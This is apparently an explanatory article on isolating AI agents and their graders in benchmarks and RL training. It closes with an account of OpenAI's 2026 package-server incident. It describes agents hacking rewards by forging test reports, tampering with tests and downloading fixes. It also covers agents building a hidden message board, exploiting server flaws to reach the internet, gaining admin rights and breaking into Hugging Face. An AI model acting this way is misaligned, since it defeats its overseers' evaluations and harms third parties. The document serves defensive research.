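It also can't repair a bad baseline. One sandbox had an unexplained fault in its testing software before its first use. The fault was part of the baseline, so the check accepted it, and four solutions wrongly scored zero. Amazon now retires a sandbox if it produces no result, or one that contradicts an earlier grading of the same solution. It also reuses each sandbox at most eight times, which limits how many scores an undetected fault can spoil.

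How often reuse works depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from public Python projects, Sandman needed a new sandbox after 8 of 64,199 checks. On SWE-Gym, it needed one after 23.7% of checks, mostly because the tests had rebuilt parts of the software. Reusing ready-made sandboxes cut the number of new sandboxes per grading by 29% compared with using each one once. But the reused sandboxes sat idle between tasks, and creating grading sandboxes on demand used the least machine time in replays of recorded runs. Amazon currently uses a fresh sandbox for each grading by default.

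*CUA-Sandbox* (2026) describes a more aggressive approach for agents that operate desktop software. Many simulated worlds share running applications, so the applications don't have to start again for every rollout, and each world keeps its own changeable data in a private "capsule". But the separation depends on the designers identifying all the data that a rollout can change, since anything they miss could pass to a neighbouring world.

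### Correct solutions that fail offline

Isolation can change a score even without tampering. Yan and colleagues graded the reference solutions to all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks while varying eight conditions, such as network access, memory and time zone. Fifteen solutions passed under some conditions and failed under others. Blocking outgoing traffic changed the result for 11 of them, and processor limits changed it for the other four.

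*Arctic-SWE* reports a similar number for the same benchmark. Nine tasks were solvable with network access but timed out in every offline rollout, because their tests sent files to public websites or checked live links. In offline training, a correct solution to one of these tasks would score zero.

Amazon now grades each task's reference solution before training and rejects the task if the solution fails under the job's own settings. It also grades an empty solution, which should fail. The empty solution passed on two SWE-bench Verified tasks. In one group of training runs, roughly a fifth of the successes on those two tasks were wrong, and these made up about 0.3% of all scores.

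There is no evidence yet that these measures produce a better model. In six pairs of training runs, Amazon compared models trained with the task check, sandbox reuse and tokens on most grading sandboxes with models trained without these changes. The models trained with the changes solved 46.1% of held-out tasks on average, and those trained without them solved 48.4%. The difference may be unrelated to isolation, because the two groups also trained on slightly different tasks.

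Checking only the reference solution can miss other correct solutions that need network resources the reference doesn't use. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) regraded offline agents' solutions that a benchmark had accepted. For 59 solutions written in the programming language Go, this prevented the grader from downloading libraries. All 59 still passed, but the true failure rate could be as high as 4.95% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/59)), assuming the solutions are independent.

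In the same study, Ding and colleagues also examined tasks whose reference solution updates a library. The offline grader stored exactly the libraries that the reference solution needed. It rejected 6 of 15 correct solutions, all of which passed once the researchers added the libraries those solutions used. On one task, three models had chosen library versions that the grader didn't have. The researchers picked these tasks because they were likely to cause trouble, so 6 in 15 isn't a typical rate.

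### Wrong successes with an open network

Leaving the network open causes the opposite error by inflating scores. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain of the coding-tool company Cursor reran SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, after removing the projects' history and restricting internet access. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score for Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

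Some of that drop could have come from honest solutions that needed the internet. But the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions, which suggests that these limits rarely block honest work. Wrong successes therefore seem to be the larger problem for recent models, at least on public bugs whose fixes are online.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised benchmark, reports that some agents on a closed network built fake versions of libraries they couldn't download. Their solutions passed in their own sandboxes but failed in a clean one, where the fake libraries didn't exist. Amazon's separate grading sandbox should catch the same trick.

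Operators can also allow access to only part of the network. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes rules for each sandbox that distinguish between websites, individual pages and types of request. The rules become stricter after setup, before the agent's first command. Unlike Amazon's all-or-nothing guard, such rules could let a sandbox download a package but not upload a file.

### Memory limits

Memory limits also protect neighbours, but they can affect scores. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when the two were equal, a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, removing the resource limits cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5% and raised the success rate by 6 percentage points.

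Only part of that gain came from fewer crashes. With more than about three times the recommended resources, agents could also use resource-intensive methods, such as installing large libraries, which made the test easier. Anthropic recommends setting the resource limit somewhat above the guaranteed amount.

Sandman sets each sandbox's memory request and memory limit to the same value. Its sandboxes use 1.9% of their requested memory on average, so most stay far below the limit. But 22 reference solutions in SWE-Gym, all for the data-processing library Modin, ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes and passed at 16.

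## Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach: SplitBench

Amazon runs its tests in a separate, clean sandbox, so an agent can't tamper with them while it works. But the agent's code runs in that sandbox too, alongside the tests. SplitBench, a grading framework that Houlamy and colleagues presented in November 2026, separates running the tests from grading the results. A trusted program called the Oracle stores the expected answers and determines whether an attempt passes, and the agent's code never runs alongside it.

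### Why a clean sandbox isn't enough

A grader has to call a function to test it, and the test program often does so by loading the agent's code into its own process. The code then has the same rights as the test, so it might find the value the test will check against or replace a failure with a pass.

SWE-bench applies the agent's changes in a fresh container but grades them from the log that the tests produce there. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that nine added lines of code could turn almost every result into a pass. Their automated auditor, BenchJack, earned near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from almost 100% to below 10%.

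In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks without showing them the grading code. The models succeeded on 409 (22%). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks. These figures measure how many tasks can be cheated on, not how often agents cheat unprompted.

### Six classes of attack

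Houlamy and colleagues sort the known attacks into six classes. A single attack can belong to more than one.

| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of evaluation information | The agent obtains expected answers or hidden tests |
| Forged observations | The agent's code reports false results, and the grader accepts them |
| Tampering with acceptance checks | The agent changes the tests, the scoring code or the tools they depend on |
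| Cross-case interference | Something left behind by one test changes the result of another |
| Malicious evidence | The agent's code produces output that disrupts the program reading it |
| Access-policy misuse | The agent contacts destinations the task doesn't need, or misuses a permitted one |

One Terminal-Bench task is vulnerable to cross-case interference. It asks for a single file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The original tests run both versions in the same environment, so the Python version can replace the compiled C version before the tests run it.

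Houlamy and colleagues found that an early Oracle was vulnerable to malicious evidence. It used a number reported by the agent's code to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the host's memory. Every Oracle now runs under a memory limit.

### Grading one line of code

In one task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the agent has to extend the interpreter for a small scripting language called ABS so that `"abcdef"[::2]` takes every second character and returns `"ace"`. In the original benchmark, one test file contains the expression, the expected value and the comparison, and it runs in the same environment as the agent's interpreter.

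In SplitBench, the agent first edits the interpreter in its own environment. It can try any number of expressions, but none of these trials count. It can reach only the websites the task allows, and a relay forwards its requests to the AI model. The relay adds the account credentials, so the agent never has a key it could use elsewhere.

After the agent's environment has stopped, SplitBench compares the interpreter's source folder with the original and collects the changed files as the candidate, except for test files and previously compiled code. Running programs can't be transferred. If the agent has replaced a system tool outside the source folder, the replacement isn't transferred either.

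SplitBench then puts the candidate into a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the interpreter. It groups the tests into cases, usually following the benchmark's own grouping, and gives each case a new evaluation environment with no network connection. The Oracle sends in a list of expressions without their answers. A small program called the adapter runs each expression through the interpreter and returns the result.

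SplitBench checks that the reply has the right format and isn't too large. The Oracle then compares the returned value with its stored value, `"ace"`, and SplitBench deletes the environment. The full task has 12 tests with 109 inputs, divided into four cases, and the agent must pass all four.

Some tasks require only a file, such as a list of the best moves in a chess position. The Oracle reads these files directly and doesn't have to run any of the agent's code.

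### When the agent's code controls the test environment

Suppose the modified interpreter takes over the whole evaluation environment and replaces the adapter. It can now read `"abcdef"[::2]`, but the expected value `"ace"` isn't in that environment. It can report that every test passed, but the Oracle checks only the returned values. To pass, the code has to return `"ace"`, which for a well-tested task normally means solving the task.

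The code also can't send the expressions to another agent, because it has no network and its environment disappears when the case ends. It can't pass off one case's results as another's, since SplitBench labels results by the environment they came from. If the code crashes the adapter or returns nonsense, the case fails. Only an infrastructure fault, such as a failure of the container software, makes an attempt invalid.

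This is a stricter form of OpenSSH's privilege separation, because the candidate receives nothing back from the Oracle. The Oracle's code can be public; only the expected answers, any unreleased test inputs and a random seed need to stay secret.

One gap remains in the regression tests, which check existing features. Some DeepSWE tasks have thousands of these tests, and rewriting them all would have taken a lot of work, so in 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks the Oracle accepts the original test software's pass or fail reports for them. An agent that broke an existing feature could forge these reports to hide the damage, though it would still have to return correct values for the new feature.

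### Converting 180 tasks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and succeeded with 180. AI agents did most of the work, at a median cost of about $10 per task. One agent rewrote the grading and another reviewed it for mistakes. The reviewer found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including at least one security problem in 67, so a single agent would have produced many unsafe graders.

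| Why a task didn't convert | Tasks |
|---|---|
| It needs special privileges or changes to system files | 5 |
| It has a speed target | 4 |
| Its result is a running program, such as a server | 3 |
| Its result lies outside the folders that SplitBench can collect | 2 |
| It is too large for SplitBench or the test machine | 5 |
| Its reference solution fails the original tests | 2 |
| A safety filter stopped the agent doing the conversion | 1 |

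The first four rows are limits of the design. SplitBench transfers files, so it can't carry over a running server. A speed test needs a trustworthy clock, but the agent's code controls the environment that would do the timing. Zeng and colleagues moved the timing into a separate process for KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics-processor code. Claude Opus 5 still cheated successfully in 92.5% of attempts when it could read the grading code.

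Of the 22 unconverted tasks, 21 come from Terminal-Bench, and many involve managing a computer system. The converted Terminal-Bench therefore tests a somewhat narrower set of skills than the original.

To check that the new graders were faithful, Houlamy and colleagues had two models attempt the tasks and ran both the new and original graders on each set of finished files. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the test files or added faulty tests of its own, which the original grader ran. In five others, the original grader counted crashed tests as passes.

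The comparison leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench should have graded but didn't because of an error in two conversions. Counting those as disagreements would lower the agreement only to 98.2%. It also leaves out five tasks whose original tests check something that a copy of the files doesn't preserve, such as a server the agent left running.

### An attacker with the grading code

During conversion, the agents wrote 429 attacks tailored to the tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion to the study only if it rejected all its attacks, so SplitBench's zero is less informative than the 230 accepted by the original graders, which nobody had adjusted to the attacks.

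In a harder follow-up test, Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to earn a pass on each task without solving it. In one attempt per task, the model had a description of SplitBench's design. In another, it could also read the adapter and the Oracle's code, but not the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts.

| | Design description only | Grading code as well |
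|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because of weak tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed because of a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

Weak tests account for most of the passes. One task asks the agent to count the tokens (pieces of text) in a dataset and write the total to a file. The original test only checks that the correct number appears somewhere in the file, so the attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million. SplitBench accepted the file because it keeps each benchmark's own rules for what counts as correct. Of the 47 passes that relied on weak tests, 40 also succeeded under the original graders, and the other seven failed there for unrelated reasons.

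The weak tests affected 34 tasks, 29 from Terminal-Bench (43% of the converted Terminal-Bench tasks) and five from DeepSWE (about 4% of the DeepSWE ones). The 75% rejection rate therefore depends heavily on which benchmark SplitBench grades.

The rejection rate could also overstate SplitBench's resistance. The attacker was told to stop if it found no way to cheat, so it may have given up in some of the rejected attempts. The experiment found no flaw in SplitBench, which is good evidence that its grading resists cheating. But the attacker was barred from attacking the container, the network relay and the host, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent could break out and reach the Oracle.

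### Would a stronger sandbox have stopped these attacks?

Houlamy and colleagues argue that stronger isolation wouldn't stop most attacks on grading, because the fault lies in the access policy. These attacks use access that the benchmark itself provides, since the grader runs in the environment where the agent worked or accepts what the agent's code reports. If the same setup were moved from a container into a microVM, the grader would still accept a forged test report.

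Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) test this argument fairly directly in *BenchShield*. They collected 419 episodes of reward hacking on 178 versions of benchmark tasks and worked out which episodes each defence would have made impossible on its own.

| Defence | Estimated effect on the tasks exposed |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the grader | Removes 82–95% of the exposure to leaked answers, tampering, undeclared files and false reward sources |
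| Ordinary user account for the agent | Removes roughly half of the exposure to leaks and tampering |
| Read-only task files | Removes about a third of the exposure to tampering |
| System-call and privilege restrictions | Removes 2% |
| No outgoing network connections | Removes 2% |

These results support Houlamy and colleagues. Moving the grader outside the sandbox helps a lot, while strengthening the sandbox by restricting system calls helps little. None of the defences helped when a grader treated a crash as a pass, or when the tests didn't capture what the task required.

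The estimate for blocking the network may not apply to other benchmarks, because most cheating in this collection happened inside the sandbox. Cursor's tests suggested that network access matters more when the tasks are public software bugs.

Strong isolation is still necessary. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the host machine. SplitBench runs on Docker, so the same kind of escape would defeat all its boundaries. Houlamy and colleagues assume that operators keep the isolation mechanism secure, and say a microVM could replace Docker without changing the rest of the design.

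Moving the grader isn't enough, either. Zeng and colleagues put the graders for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in their own sandboxes, but the tests still ran alongside the agent's code. Two AI agents then took turns attacking and repairing each grader for up to 15 rounds. The table shows how Claude Opus 5 did against each version.

| Grader | Honest attempts that passed | Successful cheating, with known attacks as hints | Successful cheating, with the grading code |
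|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| In a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| In a separate sandbox, after repairs | 91.2% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The fall in the success rate from 95.4% to 18.3% overstates how much protection the separate sandbox provides. The hints described attacks on the old setup and probably misled the model, which succeeded in 30.1% of attempts without hints. The separate sandbox made little difference to an attacker that could read the grading code.

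The 63.1% in the last row isn't directly comparable with the 25% of attempts that passed SplitBench, because the models and tasks differed and SplitBench withheld the expected answers even from its best-informed attacker. The two approaches could be combined, since SplitBench protects the verdict and the repairs strengthen weak tests. But repairs can make a test too strict. When Zeng and colleagues removed all their checks on the repairs, including tests against known legitimate solutions, the pass rate for honest attempts fell to 71.2%.

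A simpler design keeps the answers in the grading environment but runs the agent's code under an account that can't read them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) does this with the operating system's file permissions. For some tasks it also changes the inputs of public tests, so an agent can't pass by memorizing the published answers. SplitBench has no such protection, and 12 of the attacker's 64 passes relied on public answers.

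### From benchmarks to training

A benchmark can withhold the final score from the agent. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), agents try to improve another AI system. The test data and grader are in a separate container, and there is no network access. Each agent gets feedback on practice problems and then submits one system, which the grader tests once on hidden problems without returning a score to the agent.

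Training can't work this way, because the reward has to influence the model. Over many rounds, the model could memorize hidden answers that never change, such as which chest holds the diamond.

SplitBench would also multiply the number of grading sandboxes. The ABS task needs four per attempt. If that were typical, a run with 13,000 attempts, about the size of Amazon's, would need 52,000 grading sandboxes instead of 13,000. Amazon found it could sometimes reuse grading sandboxes, but SplitBench forbids reuse so that nothing can pass from one case to another. Houlamy and colleagues tested SplitBench only on benchmarks.

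### Avalon-M1: full rights and no trust

*Avalon-M1* describes how the company General Reasoning trained a model in 147 environments to work in teams of up to nine agents. The agents on a team share a root account in a gVisor sandbox, so they can rewrite almost any file there, including the programming tools, the files that the grader will examine, and the program that carries out the platform's commands. General Reasoning therefore trusts nothing inside the sandbox. It trusts only gVisor itself, the server that runs each environment, and the services outside the sandbox, such as the network proxy.

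Reference answers stay on the environment server. Hidden tests enter the sandbox only when the agent submits its work. This rule is weaker than SplitBench's because the tests are then in the same sandbox as the agent's code. The network rules are outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change them.

To detect tampering, the server compares the tools and the graded inputs with a record from the start of the task. The record includes when each file last changed. An agent with root can alter a file's ordinary modification date, but not this change time, because gVisor doesn't let it set the clock. The check still depends partly on tools inside the sandbox. General Reasoning says an agent could in principle replace several of them together, but hasn't seen this happen.

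It also considered four other defences and rejected them.

| Rejected defence | Reason |
|---|---|
| Relying only on isolation while the submitted program runs | This limits what the program can do, but not what it contains, such as a stored table of answers |
| Building and grading submissions on the environment server | The agent's code would run next to the reference answers, with network access, on a machine that every session shares |
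| Verifying the checking tools from inside the sandbox | An agent with root also controls whatever does the verifying |
| Refusing to grade unless the program runs in an inner jail | An agent could break the jail on purpose, and its attempt would end without a grade |

The last reason matters because an ungraded attempt avoids a zero. General Reasoning records a failed jail in the result but still grades the work. SplitBench handles the same problem by counting any error inside the evaluation environment as a failure.

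Many of the problems General Reasoning found during training did not involve breaking out of a sandbox. Sixty environments revealed part of the reference answer, most often through feedback or error messages. One listed every hidden test by name after each failed submission. The company made 305 fixes in 114 of its environment repositories.

When one shortcut was blocked, agents often found another. After General Reasoning removed the later history from one collection of software projects, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its fix from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

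Some agents exploited weak scoring without touching the grader. When the task was to write a C compiler, one agent used an existing compiler to work out the right outputs for the public test programs and stored them in a table. The table still worked when the grader renamed variables and changed the spacing, and the agent scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. When the grader made deeper changes to the test programs, the table failed in 98.6% of cases. Generating new programs each time the grader runs would solve the problem completely.

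Other agents gave the same answer every time. In a task to write a graphics driver, 93% of one group of visible tests expected an error, so a driver that always reported an error did well. One remedy for tests with valid and invalid inputs is a score called Youden's J:

J = (share of valid inputs accepted) + (share of invalid inputs rejected) − 1

A program that rejects everything gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and one that guesses at random gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 on average. Only a program that tells the two kinds of input apart earns a positive score. One of General Reasoning's environments had instead multiplied the two shares, which gave 0 for a constant answer but 0.25 for random guessing.

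### LEGO-RL: a separate guard and a hidden history

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong that repairs real software projects. A privileged process runs beside the agent and controls its network connection. The agent can't change this process, which applies one set of rules while the agent works and another while the tests run.

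LEGO-RL also reduces each project's history to a single entry so the agent can't look up the real fix, then restores the full history before grading. It withholds the tests until the agent has finished and undoes any changes the agent made to test files. Du and colleagues measured how often some of these problems occurred before adding the defences.

| Problem | Frequency before the defences |
|---|---|
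| Agent reads the project's history | 4.6–20.5% |
| Agent edits test files | 2.4–19.4% |
| Agent downloads the real fix | 1.9% |
| Grader mistakenly applies the reference solution | 2.5% of the tasks inspected |

Du and colleagues don't report the same figures after adding the defences, so it isn't clear how much each one helped. In the last case, the agent does nothing wrong, but the grader can reward it regardless of what it submits. They removed the tasks where this could happen.

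Unlike SplitBench, LEGO-RL tests the finished work in the sandbox where the agent worked. It hides the tests until then, which protects them while the agent is working, but the agent's code still runs alongside them during grading and might be able to forge a result. Du and colleagues don't claim to block every form of reward hacking.

LEGO-RL excludes attempts from training if they end in a timeout or a setup failure, which happened in 2.4% to 7.1% of attempts. This keeps the model from learning the wrong thing from infrastructure faults. But if an agent could cause a timeout, it could avoid a score of zero, much as it could by breaking General Reasoning's inner jail. DeepSeek accepts the opposite risk by counting a rollout as failed when the agent crashes its environment.

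*IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes similar protections in another training system, which also discards attempts confirmed as reward hacking. Discarding an attempt stops training from reinforcing it. Scoring it zero would also discourage it if another attempt at the same task succeeded.

### Correct results by the wrong route

The Oracle can check that a value is right but not how the agent's code produced it. In one of the three faked implementations that passed SplitBench, the agent was supposed to add a set of statistical functions to a data library. Instead of implementing them, its code called another library that already had them, which returned correct values every time.

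Zheng and colleagues describe two similar cases in which the grader ran in its own environment. In one, an agent had to prove a mathematical statement in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Its submission switched off part of the checking, and the grader accepted an invalid proof. In the other, an agent had to work out which customer records belonged to the same person. It found the hidden answers online, submitted them in the required format, and received full marks. A different agent did the same task honestly and received the same score.

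Better tests could have caught the invalid proof, but they couldn't have distinguished the two sets of customer records, because a copied answer can be identical to an honest one. Telling them apart requires evidence of how the agent worked.

BenchShield collects such evidence from the infrastructure, including network requests and the files that reach the grader, and uses AI models to interpret the unclear parts. It reached a verdict in 126 of 144 test runs and was right in 96% of those. A model given only the final result and the agent's own record of its work was right 36% of the time.

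Houlamy and colleagues would use this kind of review to inform a person's decision, not to change scores automatically, because the agent writes part of the record and could mislead an automated reviewer. That is feasible for a benchmark with 180 tasks, but in a training run with 13,000 attempts, people could read only a sample. BenchShield's full analysis costs $5 to $10 per run, or $65,000 to $130,000 for every attempt in that training run. Its basic checks need no AI model and take less than two minutes, but they would miss the copied customer records because BenchShield relies on AI models to judge where an answer came from.

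## A shared service as a way out: OpenAI's package server, May to July 2026

In July 2026, around 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, largely to fool their grader, which they believed checked how they had reached their answers, as BenchShield does. Their sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents got out through a package server that OpenAI had given them for installing software.

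### One server for everyone's packages

Before the incident, OpenAI ran each attempt in its own container, with tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the network rules were separate from the container and varied by task. Some tasks had no internet access, while others could fetch pages through a web cache, a shared service that applied central rules to browsing.

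The containers got packages from an internal server running Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. Such a server keeps copies of packages. If an agent requests one that the server doesn't have, the server fetches it from a public registry and stores it for the next agent.

The shared package server was a reasonable compromise at the time. It let agents install software without the risks of an open internet connection and gave OpenAI one place to apply rules. Its stored copies of packages also made runs less dependent on public registries.

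In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing packages. That was true of an agent's direct connections, but the package server could contact the internet.

### A shared credential with too many rights

Many containers logged in to the server with the same credential. The login didn't identify the agent, so the server couldn't confine each agent to its own files. OpenAI also couldn't revoke the credential for one agent without revoking it for every other agent that used it.

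The credential also let agents store files, although installing a package only requires reading them. OpenAI's list of events calls it a "reader" credential, which suggests that nobody meant it to allow storing files.

Removing the right to store files is hard because a cache stores things in response to requests. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, to investigate the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that in July agents could leave messages using only the permissions needed to install packages. They add that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could see what others were downloading, which showed them that other agents were at work.

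Finally, the server had an internet connection that its users lacked. Security engineers call such a program a "confused deputy" if a user can trick it into using its rights for them. OpenAI's network apparently didn't confine the server to package registries, since agents that gained control of its requests could contact arbitrary websites.

### Notes that required no break-in

On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it couldn't get because it had no internet access. It tried to attack the package server to get online and failed, but it found that it could store a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that was missing from its task. It left a note on the server asking any agent that had the file to upload it.

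Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents built this message board with the credential they had, without exploiting any vulnerability. They could communicate because all the containers could use the same server, even though the isolation between containers had not failed.

By contrast, agents had to exploit flaws in the server's software to reach the internet through it and to gain administrator rights on it. Several of these flaws were previously unknown.

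| Boundary | How agents crossed it | Access gained | What agents changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbouring sandboxes | Rights they already had | Other agents' notes and files | Stored messages on the server |
| Network policy | Software flaws | The public internet | Used other people's accounts and posted data on outside services |
| Between agents and the server's controls | Software flaws | Administrator rights on the server | Created accounts and installed add-ons |

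The web cache also allowed more than OpenAI intended. On May 26, agents in an unrelated training run used the cache and login tokens that other people had accidentally made public to create a repository on Hugging Face. They then set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service and sent a Google search through it. OpenAI has found no connection between these actions and the July break-in.

### Drawing an agent's reach

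The simplified directed graph below shows an agent's transitive reach. A and B are two agents' sandboxes, P is the package server, R is the public package registries, and W is the rest of the internet. An arrow from one point to another means the first can send something to the second.

```
A ⇄ P ⇄ B
    P → R
    P → W
```

A's direct contacts are the points one arrow away. Its transitive reach, T(A), contains the points it can affect through a path of two or more arrows, if every service along the path passes A's influence on.

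When the server works as intended, it passes A's files to B and A's package requests to the registries. It also has a connection to the rest of the internet but doesn't let A use it. An agent that controls the server's requests can use all of the server's connections.

| | Direct contacts of A | T(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Server working as intended | P | B, R |
| Server compromised | P | B, R, W |

The arrows and A's direct contacts are the same in both rows, so a start-up test like the one in *Arctic-SWE*, which tries to contact a forbidden address from inside the sandbox, would pass in both. To find the gap, a tester would have to list the server's connections and assume that an agent could gain control of all of them.

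Even a server with no flaws might have given A some access to the internet. OpenAI allowed some agents to use the web cache. If B was one of them, A could have used the message board to ask B to download something and leave it on the server. The agent that asked for the protein database similarly reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone supplied it.

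### Which connection to remove

Each change in the next table removes an arrow or a right from the graph.

| Change | Notes between agents | Internet through a compromised server |
|---|---|---|
| None | Possible | Possible |
| Read-only credential | Still possible if requests leave traces that others can see | Possible |
| Separate credential and private storage for each agent | Prevented | Possible |
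| Server can contact only package registries (no P → W) | Possible | Registries only |
| Server holds a fixed stock of packages and has no internet connection (no P → R or P → W) | Possible | Prevented |
| No package server (no A → P) | Prevented | Prevented |

For internet access, the package server's own connection to the internet mattered most. On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet directly from there. OpenAI's outbound controls still blocked the connection. The agent then got online through the package server.

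Limiting the server to registries would still have left some risk, because some sites that host packages and code also accept uploads. A fixed set of packages would be safer, but some correct solutions would fail because a library was missing, as happened in the tests by Ding and colleagues.

Keeping agents' storage separate would have stopped them from sharing what they learned, though it wouldn't have protected the server. OpenAI says the first successful use of the server to reach the internet, on May 26, relied partly on information from the message board. If 1,200 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw, there is a 70% chance (1 − 0.999^1,200) that at least one finds it. When they work separately, only the agents that find the flaw can use it, which is about one on average. When they share notes, all 1,200 can use it once one of them has found it.

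### From the first note to disclosure

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | Agents store a file on the server, the earliest case OpenAI has found |
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights on the server |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the evaluation continues |
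| July 4–6 | The server fails under the load, and OpenAI discovers the intrusion and rebuilds it |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
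| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents' role |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw that an agent was using the message board and that some agents had internet access they weren't supposed to have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this and the June 27 alert among the signs the company failed to act on.

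Investigators traced the June alert to agents that were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. But the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents were taking a hacking test, so suspicious traffic may have looked like part of the exercise. By then the agents had held administrator rights on the server for a day, and they kept them for more than a week.

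OpenAI took the matter more seriously after the server went down on July 4. Over the next two days, it removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable routes it knew about and restricted the types of request agents could make. It also moved to a freshly built server, which erased the message board as a side effect. On July 6, the new server blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses.

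These repairs dealt with the known route to administrator rights, but the server was still connected to the internet and agents could still write to it. The earliest transcript that Wijk and colleagues reviewed begins at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. An agent reached an outside website about three hours later, and by the following afternoon agents were exchanging messages through folder names.

Removing the shared credential didn't end write access, because the new server accepted some requests without a login. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an agent rebuilt the board with such requests. According to ToolsLib (2026), JFrog warns in its release notes that attackers could combine several of the flaws into a critical attack if anonymous access is on. JFrog leaves anonymous access off by default and advises against using it in production.

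flyingpenguin's *Black Hat OpenAI Presentation Digs a Deeper Hole*, a post on a security blog, criticizes OpenAI for rebuilding the server while agents could still write to it. That criticism is fair. The post also faults OpenAI for discovering the channel through an outage instead of monitoring, but the later technical report shows that monitoring did pick it up on June 27. The knowledge just didn't reach the right people. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response weren't aware of the message board's existence or significance, so they had little reason to close it.

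JFrog emphasizes that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. But a patch only fixes a flaw that somebody has reported. Agents had been reaching the internet through the server for almost six weeks before the July repairs, and afterwards they used a separate, previously unknown flaw.

The rebuild also couldn't undo what a model had already learned. Most of the agents in the July incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. According to Simon Willison's timeline of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, this training began on June 11, when agents could already use the message board and reach the internet. In one training run that contributed to the model, serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply, while the overall rate stayed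 fairly constant. As a result, new agents probably had a stronger tendency to look for ways to use the server, even though it was empty when they started.

### What happened to Hugging Face

Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one production machine. They took production credentials and some private data, downloaded four private code repositories and modified one. Hugging Face didn't adopt the changes, and it cut off the agents' access on July 13.

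On the way, agents took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and used someone's account on another service to store files. Around the same time, agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. By July 19, they had administrator access to a research cluster and had read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says this did not affect customer data.

### Tasks that no model had solved

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve secret text called a flag. According to OpenAI, no model had produced the correct flag for 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task ((0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700)).

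Difficulty probably explains only part of the 47-fold difference in the rate of misbehavior. An agent that solves its task stops, while one that is stuck has more time to explore its surroundings and find the board. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. The effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate here.

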